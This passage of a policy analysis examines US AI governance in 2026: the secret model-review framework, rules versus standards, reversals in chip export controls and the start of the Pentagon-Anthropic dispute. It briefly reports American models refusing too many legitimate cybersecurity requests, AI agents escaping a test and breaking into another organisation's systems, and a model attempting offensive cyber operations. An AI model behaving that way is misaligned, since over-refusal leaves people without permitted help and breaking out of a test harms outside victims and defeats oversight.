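There is good evidence that AI developers struggle to know what will trigger government action. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing models, but it did not publish the framework (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only the participating companies can see the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they know more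 than a start-up would. Yet Gold found confusion inside AI companies even about which types of model the government would review. Anthropic also says that Commerce's June letter gave no specifics about the security concern behind it.

A Semafor columnist defends the White House against the suspicion that it is hiding its rules, arguing that few exist yet. This may well be true, since methods for testing such models are still immature. But unwritten rules are as hard for companies to plan around as secret ones.

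**Seeking political favour.** Personal access to officials has mattered a great deal in some cases. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Transformer reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. This gives companies a good reason to build relationships with both of them.

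However, nobody has shown that developers moved effort from safety work to lobbying, and large companies also lobby when the rules are settled. The Center for American Progress also presents a hypothetical in which the White House secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model while denying it to the other.

The most serious harm would probably be to candid reporting of problems, because the government learns about many dangers only from developers. A company that reports a flaw may get help fixing it or may lose its product the same day. Anthropic's experience does not encourage candor, since CAISI had apparently been testing its models when Commerce acted.

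The claim is still conjecture. The adviser who told Politico that companies were "walking on eggshells" was describing their reluctance to press the White House for answers, not hidden safety problems. Weeks after the June restrictions, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into another organisation's systems. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents, according to Gold. These disclosures are only weak evidence against the idea that companies had gone quiet, because the victim of a break-in may make it public, so the company gains little by staying silent. A stricter test is whether developers report flaws that only they know about, but outsiders would not see it if they failed to.

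**Delaying or hurrying releases.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but limited it at the government's request. Because OpenAI was responding to a request, this example does not show that companies delay models when they cannot predict what officials will do.

The critics give no example of a company rushing out a model to beat a restriction. A company might have reason to do so, but the critics' argument predicts both delayed and rushed releases, so almost any release date would fit it. Internal planning documents or sworn testimony about why a company chose its date would be much better evidence than the date itself.

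**Losing foreign customers.** Allied leaders have voiced this worry, including Canada's prime minister, who reportedly raised it with the Group of Seven. It is less clear that American policy is driving customers to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that the main attractions are low prices and the freedom to download and adapt the models, though he thinks Trump's "helter-skelter approach" has a chilling effect on the American industry. He added that Chinese officials may be considering limits on foreign access to their best models, in which case customers who switched would still face political risk.

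**The effect on safety.** The conclusion that improvised policy reduces safety depends on most of the earlier steps being true, and nobody has tested it directly. Ferren makes the most concrete argument, that defenders lose time with the best tools while adversaries catch up. The senators worry more that users will move to foreign models, which could expose them to espionage and censorship. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives that worry some support, since the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

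After Commerce lifted its controls, however, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both its "prior and new safeguards" and found them extremely strong. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if some of the safeguards were new, the June restrictions may have led to a real improvement. Anyone arguing that improvised policy made AI less safe has to weigh that improvement against any harm.

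### Regime uncertainty

The economist Robert Higgs made an older version of this argument about the 1930s. In *Regime Uncertainty* (1997) he asked why private investment in the United States stayed so low for so long during the Great Depression. He concluded that from about 1935 business owners were no longer confident of keeping control of their property and its income. Franklin Roosevelt's administration had become openly hostile to them, and they could not tell how far it would go.

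Higgs called this regime uncertainty, which differs from the burden of any particular rule. Investors can subtract a known tax from a factory's expected profit and see whether it is still worth building, but they cannot make that calculation when they fear that the government may change the terms of ownership. Investors with this fear will put off the longest-lived projects first.

Higgs drew part of his evidence from opinion polls. In a survey that *Fortune* magazine published in November 1941, only about 7 per cent of business executives expected free enterprise to return after the war much as it had been, while about 40 per cent expected a semi-socialised economy or an outright dictatorship. Higgs also used bond prices. In the mid-1930s investors began to demand a much larger premium for holding long-term corporate bonds instead of short-term ones, which is consistent with fear about the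 more distant future.

Critics think that other causes explain more. Christina Romer, in *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992), had already credited most of the recovery to growth in the money supply. She noted that output grew by more than 8 per cent a year between 1933 and 1937, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses were paralysed. Higgs could answer that he was explaining long-term private investment, which recovered much less than output did. When businesses complained of uncertainty after the 2008 financial crisis, economists who stress demand, such as Paul Krugman, argued that firms were holding back mainly because they had too few customers. Executives who dislike a president may also give pollsters gloomy answers without changing what they build.

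Like Higgs's investors, AI developers in 2026 worry less about a written rule than about what officials will do next. But Higgs described a fear for property itself across a whole economy, whereas Commerce restricted two models from one company for 18 days. Investors are also still putting enormous sums into AI. They might have invested even more under steadier rules, but uncertainty about policy cannot be deterring investment nearly as much as Higgs claimed it did in the 1930s.

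### Whether predictability is worth wanting

All regulation creates some uncertainty about outcomes, but the critics are concerned with uncertainty about the process. A drug company does not know whether the regulator will approve its new medicine, but it does know which trials to run, who will judge them and how to appeal. The senators asked for much the same things for AI developers: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, timelines for decisions and a route to reconsideration.

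Formal rules do not guarantee stability. The Commerce Department issued Biden's AI Diffusion Rule as a formal regulation, then announced its end about four months later. A company that had reorganised its overseas business to comply would have wasted much of the effort.

Another objection is that a predictable bad policy may be worse than an erratic one. If a government ignored every warning about dangerous models, or banned every new release, companies could easily plan around it, but the policy would still be bad. Commerce dropped its June restrictions in less than three weeks, while Congress might take years to repeal a mistaken statute. This is a serious problem for the view that steadiness alone makes AI safer. The critics can defend the narrower claim that, of two equally strict policies, the one with published standards is better because companies can prepare for it and challenge mistakes.

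Even that may have exceptions, because a company that does not know where the limit lies may stay well clear of it, much as taxpayers are more careful when they cannot tell whom the authorities will audit. Some of that caution would be good for safety, but it can go too far. The U.S. Senate letter notes that the organisation OpenAI's agents had broken into used a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests. The senators suggest that American developers may be overcorrecting in response to an opaque government process. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Users were already complaining about Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions before Commerce acted on 12 June, so at least some of the caution was Anthropic's own choice.

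## The view that officials need room to act case by case

Defenders of case-by-case policy think officials who write detailed rules for AI are guessing about models that do not exist yet. A wrong guess could hold back American companies for no benefit, or leave the government without the power it needs when a dangerous model appears. People inside and outside the administration hold versions of this view, though they disagree about how much power officials should have.

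### Models that change faster than rules

One defender of this view is Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal personnel office and co-chairs Trump's new "super intelligence" task force. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst thing the government could do is "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it. The task force has 120 days to finish, and Kupor said it was too early to know what it would recommend.

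The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, points out that companies often develop a model in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The comparison is extreme, since Executive Order 14409 gives the government only 30 days with a model. But agencies usually need many months to draft a regulation, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits. A Commerce rule on frontier models finished in January 2026 would have been written before Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to take the cyber risks much more seriously.

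Delay can also weaken the US position against China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, estimated that the US led China by six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By that estimate, a company that waited a year for a rule could lose the whole lead.

Some of the relevant facts are secret. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign government has found a way into an American model, and officials might have to restrict the model that day without revealing how they knew. Such a case is hard to cover with a rule written in advance.

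Military buyers have another reason to want flexibility, because they depend on a supplier's product in operations they cannot fully foresee. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the commentator Eastman (2026) defends the Pentagon's freedom to avoid a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential missions. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon similar latitude in September.

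Some people who dislike fixed rules don't want officials to have this freedom either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks opposes an approval agency for AI and prefers product liability, under which courts decide after an injury whether the seller is responsible. Kupor and other officials similarly expect securities law to discipline companies that have outside auditors and report safety problems to their boards. Both ideas let the law adapt to new cases without requiring an official who can stop a release. The Center for Data Innovation objects to government approval before release because it brings delay and uncertainty. The same objection applies to improvised approvals, which can cause considerable delay and uncertainty.

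### Learning from new evidence

Defenders also say that critics mistake learning for inconsistency, and that a government should change its policy after discovering a serious flaw. New security reports apparently prompted the White House's change of course in June 2026. Sam Altman, whose company had just spent weeks negotiating over GPT-5.6, called the process productive. "This was our first time through it," he said, adding that there were things to learn for next time.

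Financial regulation offers a precedent. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the agency handled electronic trading systems in the 1990s. He says it "did not force that innovation into a rigid framework on day one". For several years its staff issued no-action letters, in which staff tell a firm that they will not recommend enforcement if the firm does what it has described. The SEC then used what it had learned to write a regulation that suited the new systems.

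This is probably the best historical argument for starting with individual cases. It also shows that officials who learn from cases need to publish and explain their decisions. The SEC publishes its no-action letters, so other firms can read them and work out what the staff will accept. When an agency explains which new fact changed its mind, outsiders can check whether it treats the next company with the same problem the same way. Without an explanation, they can't easily tell whether the government learned something or changed its mind for political reasons.

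### Companies that go up to the line

Another argument for discretion is that precise limits encourage companies to do everything just short of them. Suppose the National Security Agency announced that it would review any model scoring above 70 per cent on a hacking test. A developer could train its model to score 69 per cent while leaving it almost as dangerous, or sell the model and a hacking tool separately, even though customers could easily combine them.

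A developer that goes right up to a rule's limit does no harm if the limit is in the right place. It can do harm when the rule measures something that only roughly tracks the danger, such as a test score. Officials with discretion can look at what the model actually does. But the case for discretion is much weaker for rules about procedure. If developers must submit a model 30 days before release, one that submits on the last allowed day still gives the government its 30 days.

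### Rules versus standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the law professor Louis Kaplow, analyzes the economic trade-off between setting legal requirements in advance and deciding them case by case. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of that to be decided by whoever judges the conduct afterwards. Because the distinction is about timing, a rule can be simple or very complicated.

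Rules usually take more work to write, because officials must investigate and decide in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because each company has to predict how an official will apply them and each official has to decide how they apply. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it.

A simple comparison captures the cost side of this. Let *F* be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, *s* the amount the rule saves each time someone has to apply it, and *N* the number of times it applies before it goes out of date. The rule is worth writing when

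*N* × *s* > *F*.

Kupor's worry about static knowledge is about *N*, the number of cases a rule covers. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a rule takes as much extra effort as it would save over 20 cases, and that developers release 30 frontier models a year. A rule that stays useful for six months will cover 15 cases, too few to justify writing it, while one that lasts two years will cover 60 and save three times the extra effort.

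Frontier releases seem at first to suit standards better than fixed rules, because a handful of companies produce perhaps a few dozen such models a year, the models differ, and their abilities change quickly. The White House seems to have reached the same conclusion for at least part of its framework. According to Axios, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The meaning of that phrase changes with the technology, whereas a fixed score might be obsolete within months. The exclusion of open models works more like a rule, because a company knows whether it plans to publish its weights.

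However, a release involves many decisions, and some recur in nearly the same form. Every developer needs to know whom to notify, what to hand over, how long the review will take and whom to ask for reconsideration. The answers depend little on how good the model is at hacking, so a rule that sets them could last for years. There are also more of these similar decisions than there are models. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes 28 records, dated between 25 June and 17 September, in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. That is more than two a week, at a time when the government had reviewed top models from only about three companies.

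Researchers also find jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, in model after model. Yet in June the government and industry had no agreed scale for judging when one was serious enough to require action. A source told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic. A scale would still leave room for judgement in borderline cases, but it would let a company tell a routine flaw from an emergency.

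The amount at stake matters too. Kaplow's costs include what companies spend trying to predict a decision, and a developer that predicts wrongly may have a finished model it cannot sell. This raises *s*, so a rule can be worthwhile even when it covers few cases. But a standard costs a company less if it can get an answer before it commits itself, and Executive Order 14409 allows companies to ask early. Because there are so few large developers, officials can probably answer most of their questions personally, but a small company that officials do not know has a harder time getting an answer.

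Discretion also costs money, because a government that chooses standards over rules saves on drafting but then needs experts to judge each case. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of the AI Action Plan, more than five times its current budget. *Radical Optionality*, by the legal researchers Winter and Bullock, argues that the government should keep as many options open as possible because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, but warns that building the institutions to use those options will take years. Officials who put off both writing rules and hiring experts may be left with few good options.

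Overall, Kaplow's analysis favours using standards to judge whether a new capability is too dangerous, and rules for almost everything about how officials reach that judgement.

### Discretion, secrecy and procedure

Participants in the debate often conflate discretion, secrecy and lack of procedure. Discretion means an official may weigh the facts and decide either way. Secrecy means the official does not disclose the reasons or criteria. Lack of procedure means nobody knows in advance who will decide, on what evidence, by when, or how to object.

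Officials can have discretion without secrecy. A sentencing judge may have wide discretion over a prison term, but explains the sentence in open court and follows a procedure that both sides know. The NSA could also apply a fixed numerical threshold to every model, with no discretion, and keep the number secret. By Kaplow's reasoning, this would be the worst arrangement, because officials would do the work of writing a rule while companies still had to guess what it required.

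National security language makes the three easier to confuse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that when governments treat AI models as security "capabilities", people stop expecting the usual debate, disclosure and oversight. But the arguments from fast-changing technology and from learning support only discretion, because an official can change a decision as the facts change and still explain why.

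The five senators who criticised the administration in August drew this distinction in their letter, asking for clear standards that would still let the government act quickly "when genuine risks arise". They also asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if officials needed one.

### The case for secrecy

The defenders' best argument for secrecy is that publishing a review framework would show adversaries what the government checks and therefore what it misses. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) sets out this argument and notes that agencies routinely withhold security tests for the same reason. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to pass. These are good reasons to keep the test itself secret.

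A similar argument supports keeping the names of trusted partners secret. Anyone who wanted to steal a powerful hacking model could use a list of organisations with early access to choose targets. The government also says that the names come from confidential customer lists.

But the administration has withheld much more than this. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) observes that Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for testing models' cyber abilities but not the voluntary framework. The White House has still kept the framework private. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked in September for the "parameters of the process".

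Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the non-profit group sued the government on 1 September for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. In a letter of 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages, and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

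The claim is hard to assess from outside, but it is much more plausible for some records than for others. The framework is seven pages long, and the three large developers that saw a draft sent in edits, according to Fortune (2026). Officials may trust those companies to keep it confidential, but it is odd to take edits from companies that will be subject to the review if the main fear is that someone will learn how to pass it. The government identified a draft executive order from May as the record covering its legal authority. For that record, it did not cite national security and instead relied on an exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

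Defenders could answer that an adversary might learn something useful by combining harmless details. Courts often take this kind of argument seriously, but they can still ask for specifics. In a 2025 case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, a federal judge rejected "identical boilerplate language" as a justification for withholding several documents, according to a Department of Justice summary. The agency had to explain what harm would follow from releasing each one.

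In response to the case for secrecy, The Next Web argues that the government can publish who reviews a model and on what timeline without publishing the test. Executive Order 14409 already discloses some of this, including the 30-day limit and the NSA director's role. Publishing the rest seems unlikely to help a hacker, but it would help small developers and allies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

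### Acting without a procedure

The usual defence for the lack of procedure is urgency. If officials believe thousands of people can use a model to attack hospitals, they should not have to hold a hearing before they act. Procedures can also become slow and contentious. The Center for Data Innovation cites the government's review of books by former national security officials, a narrow process that has still produced years of disputes over delays and excessive cuts.

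Urgency is a reason to act before a hearing, and the law already allows this. Section 4713, for example, lets an agency postpone notice to a supplier in urgent cases. A proposal in War on the Rocks would likewise keep officials' power to restrict a model, but an order would lapse if they missed their deadlines for justifying it.

A procedure also helps officials who act in good faith. Protect Democracy argues that this administration has not earned the public's trust, because it has retaliated against AI companies before. An official with a sound reason for restricting a model can best answer that suspicion with a dated written finding, even if it is classified and only a judge may read it.

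## Reversals in the rules on selling AI chips abroad

Chip exports provide the longest record for judging whether federal decisions on AI follow a plan. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and officials have had to publish most of their export decisions as formal rules. The decisions since January 2025 can be judged against the AI Action Plan's two aims for chip exports, which are to sell to willing allies and to keep advanced chips from adversaries.

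### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on chips and added one on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. There were exceptions for 18 close allies and partners and for small orders, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule's stated aim was to keep powerful AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

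Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It promised a replacement "in the future". These reasons fit Trump's wish to spread American technology, and a new president is entitled to change policy.

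The way Commerce withdrew the rule is harder to defend. The department told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of that text restated older guidance, and companies could not tell which parts still applied, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

It was unclear how the rules applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI firms had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced generation, without a licence. On 31 May 2026 Commerce issued guidance that such sales had needed a licence since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*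 (2026). A spokesperson said this only clarified existing requirements. If so, the administration had left a control it wanted to keep in doubt for a year because it had not finished repealing a rule it disliked.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, making it weak enough to stay within Biden's export limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company that the chip now needed an export licence. The government said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern that fits the aim of keeping advanced computing from adversaries.

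Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reasons for the reversal that July did not address the worry about supercomputers, even though the chip was the same one that officials had stopped in April. He said on television that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

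In August, Trump said that he asked Nvidia for 20 per cent of its H20 revenue from China and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down to 15. AMD, a smaller chipmaker, agreed to pay the same share for its own chip. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said the country should get the payment in return for his approval.

The legal basis was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee for a licence application. But the companies best placed to sue preferred making a smaller profit to losing the sales. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 per cent, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

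Commerce was also willing to trade other controls. On 29 September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to the firms they own. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the extension until 9 November 2026. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). This may have been a good bargain, since American manufacturers depend on those materials, but it meant that companies could not treat the September rule as a settled judgement about security.

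### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. Eight months earlier, in April, the administration had stopped sales of the weaker H20 without warning because it thought them too risky. Commerce measures chips by "total processing performance", which combines how many operations a chip does per second with the length of the numbers it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score of about 2,400.

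The defence officials could offer, that chips age fast and Nvidia was selling a newer generation by December, was nearly as valid in April. Blackwell chips already made up 70 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales that quarter, according to *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025).

The formal change came on 15 January 2026. Until then Commerce had applied a "presumption of denial" to these chips, meaning that it would normally refuse a licence. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. Its stated reason was to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. To qualify, an exporter must show that:

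- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use up factory capacity that American customers need;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers;
- the buyer screens its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

This change looks the most like planned policy. It caps the performance and volume of chips sold abroad and puts American buyers first, which matters to frontier developers competing for the same factories' output. The Commerce Department expected it to add about 100 licence applications a year.

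The rule relaxes the policy only for chips shipped to China from the United States. The presumption of denial still applies if the same chip goes to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore. One reason may be that American officials can inspect shipments more easily at home. Another may be the 25 per cent charge. Nvidia's suppliers make these chips mainly in Taiwan, and the day before the rule took effect Trump put a 25 per cent import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200, with exemptions for most American uses. A chip that must pass through an American laboratory on its way to China can be taxed as an import, which avoids an open tax on exports. This second reason is an inference, because Commerce did not list the payment among the conditions in the rule's summary.

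### Renting chips from outside China

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in another country. The House voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by the infrastructure company Introl. Commerce then moved to close it by regulation on 19 November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after buying the chips. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s, a small fraction of the number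 in a large training cluster. Operators who already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commerce exempted online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems, which it does not consider the same kind of threat.

The stated reason was to stop companies from renting chips to get around the limits on shipping them. This fits the aim of denying China advanced computing, and the bureau has some justification for calling it "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster similarly writes that the government has expanded these controls "in fits and starts" since 2022 but that the trend is clear.

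Commerce now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there may divert them. This part of the rule fits less well with what the department said in May 2025, when it objected to downgrading countries to the second tier of Biden's diffusion rule, which had included all five. The new list is far shorter, though, and Commerce gave a specific reason for it. The rule also exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements, so an American developer can still build a data centre in Malaysia.

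Companies had little time to prepare, because Commerce released the rule on 15 November and it took effect on the 19th. The public has until January to comment. Lawyers had expected only some of the provisions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, so some operators may have to worry about past business as well as future sales.

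It is also unclear which department now makes chip policy. Commerce has the legal authority, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 they moved to add three measures on China to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chinese government objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

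Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Huang testified to the Senate the same day. The bills had been in preparation for months, but criticism of Huang from both parties sped them up, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The final text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported the next day that the text draws on all three measures.

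The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. According to a summary by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *美国加强芯片出口管制 Nvidia面临新挑战* (2026), the act would also send some licensing decisions to Congress for review. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to carry a mechanism that can detect diversion. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chip-making equipment and push Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar limits.

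According to CFi.CN, the bill is meant to write into law restrictions that had changed with each administration. It would do this for Blackwell chips, because a president cannot waive a statutory ban in return for a share of sales unless Congress allows it. The H200, whose treatment has changed most, would remain subject to case-by-case review, so the White House would keep control of it. On 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the bill, which would then need Trump's signature.

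### What Nvidia lost

These changes led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge related to the H20 in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). The company had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The actual charge lowered its adjusted profit by about $3.7 billion after tax.

Before the licence requirement took effect, Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. The requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The lost sales come to about $10.5 billion over half a year, roughly a tenth of what the company would otherwise have sold. Adding the $4.5 billion write-off would count some chips twice, because Nvidia would otherwise have sold them. The $8 billion is Nvidia's own estimate, and the company was campaigning against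 the restriction.

Nvidia said on its earnings call that the previous administration had approved the H20, that the chip had no market outside China, and that the new requirement allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, according to a transcript in AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. The complaint about the grace period is strong, because Nvidia had built the chip to satisfy the government's own limits and bore the whole cost when officials changed their minds. Still, a government worried about Chinese supercomputers has good reason not to announce a ban months ahead, since buyers would rush to stock up.

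The July promise of licences did not revive Nvidia's business in China. In November 2025 Nvidia blamed weak Chinese orders on geopolitical problems and growing competition, according to Alpha Spread's summary of its earnings call. It left China out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings* noted. A year later, ten months after the H200 rule, Nvidia was still leaving China out, according to the forecast reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

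| Forecast issued | Expected revenue for the next quarter | Data-centre chip sales to China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $45 billion | About $8 billion of H20 sales lost | Nvidia |
| November 2025 | $65 billion | None assumed | Bank of Scotland |
| August 2026 | $108 billion | None assumed | Nvidia |
| November 2026 | $130 billion | None assumed | TechPowerUp |

American policy is only partly responsible for those empty forecasts. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025, and Chinese chipmakers have improved. Nvidia kept growing despite the loss, reporting that its revenue had doubled in the year to October 2026. Jander reports that management had once put the Chinese market at $50 billion, but demand elsewhere was strong enough for the company to do without it.

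### Drift or a plan to keep China dependent

Critics say the government is wavering between protecting national security and raising money. They argue that a chip that threatens national security does not become safer when the seller pays the Treasury 15 or 25 per cent of the sale, so either the April restriction on the H20 was unnecessary or the July reversal was reckless.

Defenders see a deliberate policy of letting China buy chips good enough to keep its developers using American hardware and software, but never the best ones. They argue that a total ban would give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a captive market and the income to catch up. Several decisions fit this account. The H20 and H200 were both behind Nvidia's newest chips when the government agreed to license them, and the January rule sets a performance ceiling. Huang said in May 2025, "The president has a plan. He has a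 vision. And I trust him," according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*. His statement is weak evidence of a plan, since he was asking the president for permission to sell.

But a policy of dependence would need reliable supply. A Chinese company will not build its business on American chips if Washington may cut them off without notice, as it did in April 2025. The 25 per cent charge also makes Nvidia's chips less competitive against local ones, and the cap on shipments limits how many Chinese developers can come to rely on them. The November 2026 rule is the hardest to reconcile with this theory, because renting chips in Malaysia kept Chinese developers on American technology without giving them the hardware. Judging by Nvidia's forecasts, direct sales have not created much dependence either.

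Revenue does not explain the record very well either. Fifteen per cent of the $8 billion in quarterly H20 sales that Nvidia said it had lost would have been $1.2 billion, a trivial sum in the federal budget, and with few orders the government probably collected far less. The 2025 decisions make more sense as bargaining. Officials tightened or loosened controls as they negotiated with Beijing over rare earths and with Nvidia over a share of its sales, and they gave security reasons for restrictions they were willing to trade away. The 2026 rules are more consistent, with written conditions and measurable thresholds, and they still bar sales of the most advanced chips to China. The administration did develop a chip policy, but it did so after a year of deals, and the H200 rule wrote one of those deals into the regulations.

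### Why a revocable licence is hard to plan around

A chipmaker orders production months before delivery, so it has to guess what the licensing policy will be when the chips are ready. Let *c* be the cost of making a chip for the Chinese market, *P* its price there, *t* the share that the government takes, and *p* the chance that the company will have a valid licence on delivery. If nobody else wants the chip, building it pays on average only when

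*p* × (1 − *t*) × *P* > *c*.

Suppose the chip costs $50 to make and sells for $100. With no government share, the company needs at least a 50 per cent chance of a licence to break even. A 15 per cent share raises this to 59 per cent, and a 25 per cent share to 67 per cent. The company could plan for any of these if it knew the numbers. But the share rose from 15 to 25 per cent in four months, and the company has no good way to estimate its chance of a licence when that may depend on trade talks about magnets. It may do better to wait or to build something else.

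The H200 is less risky to export than the H20 because American customers want it too, so a refused licence need not mean a write-off. But the January conditions still create risks. They cap shipments based on how many H200s American customers buy, and those purchases decline as newer chips replace the H200. A sudden rise in American orders could also leave an exporter unable to certify that no domestic customer will wait longer.

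Nvidia has dealt with the changing rules by leaving China out of its sales forecasts. It can do this because it has more orders elsewhere than it can easily fill. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that borrowed money to build for Chinese tenants doesn't have that option, and has until February to find out whether it can keep them.

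## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 it gave Anthropic one of its four AI contracts worth up to $200 million and wanted to do more business with the company. Within eight months it declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

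### How the negotiations failed

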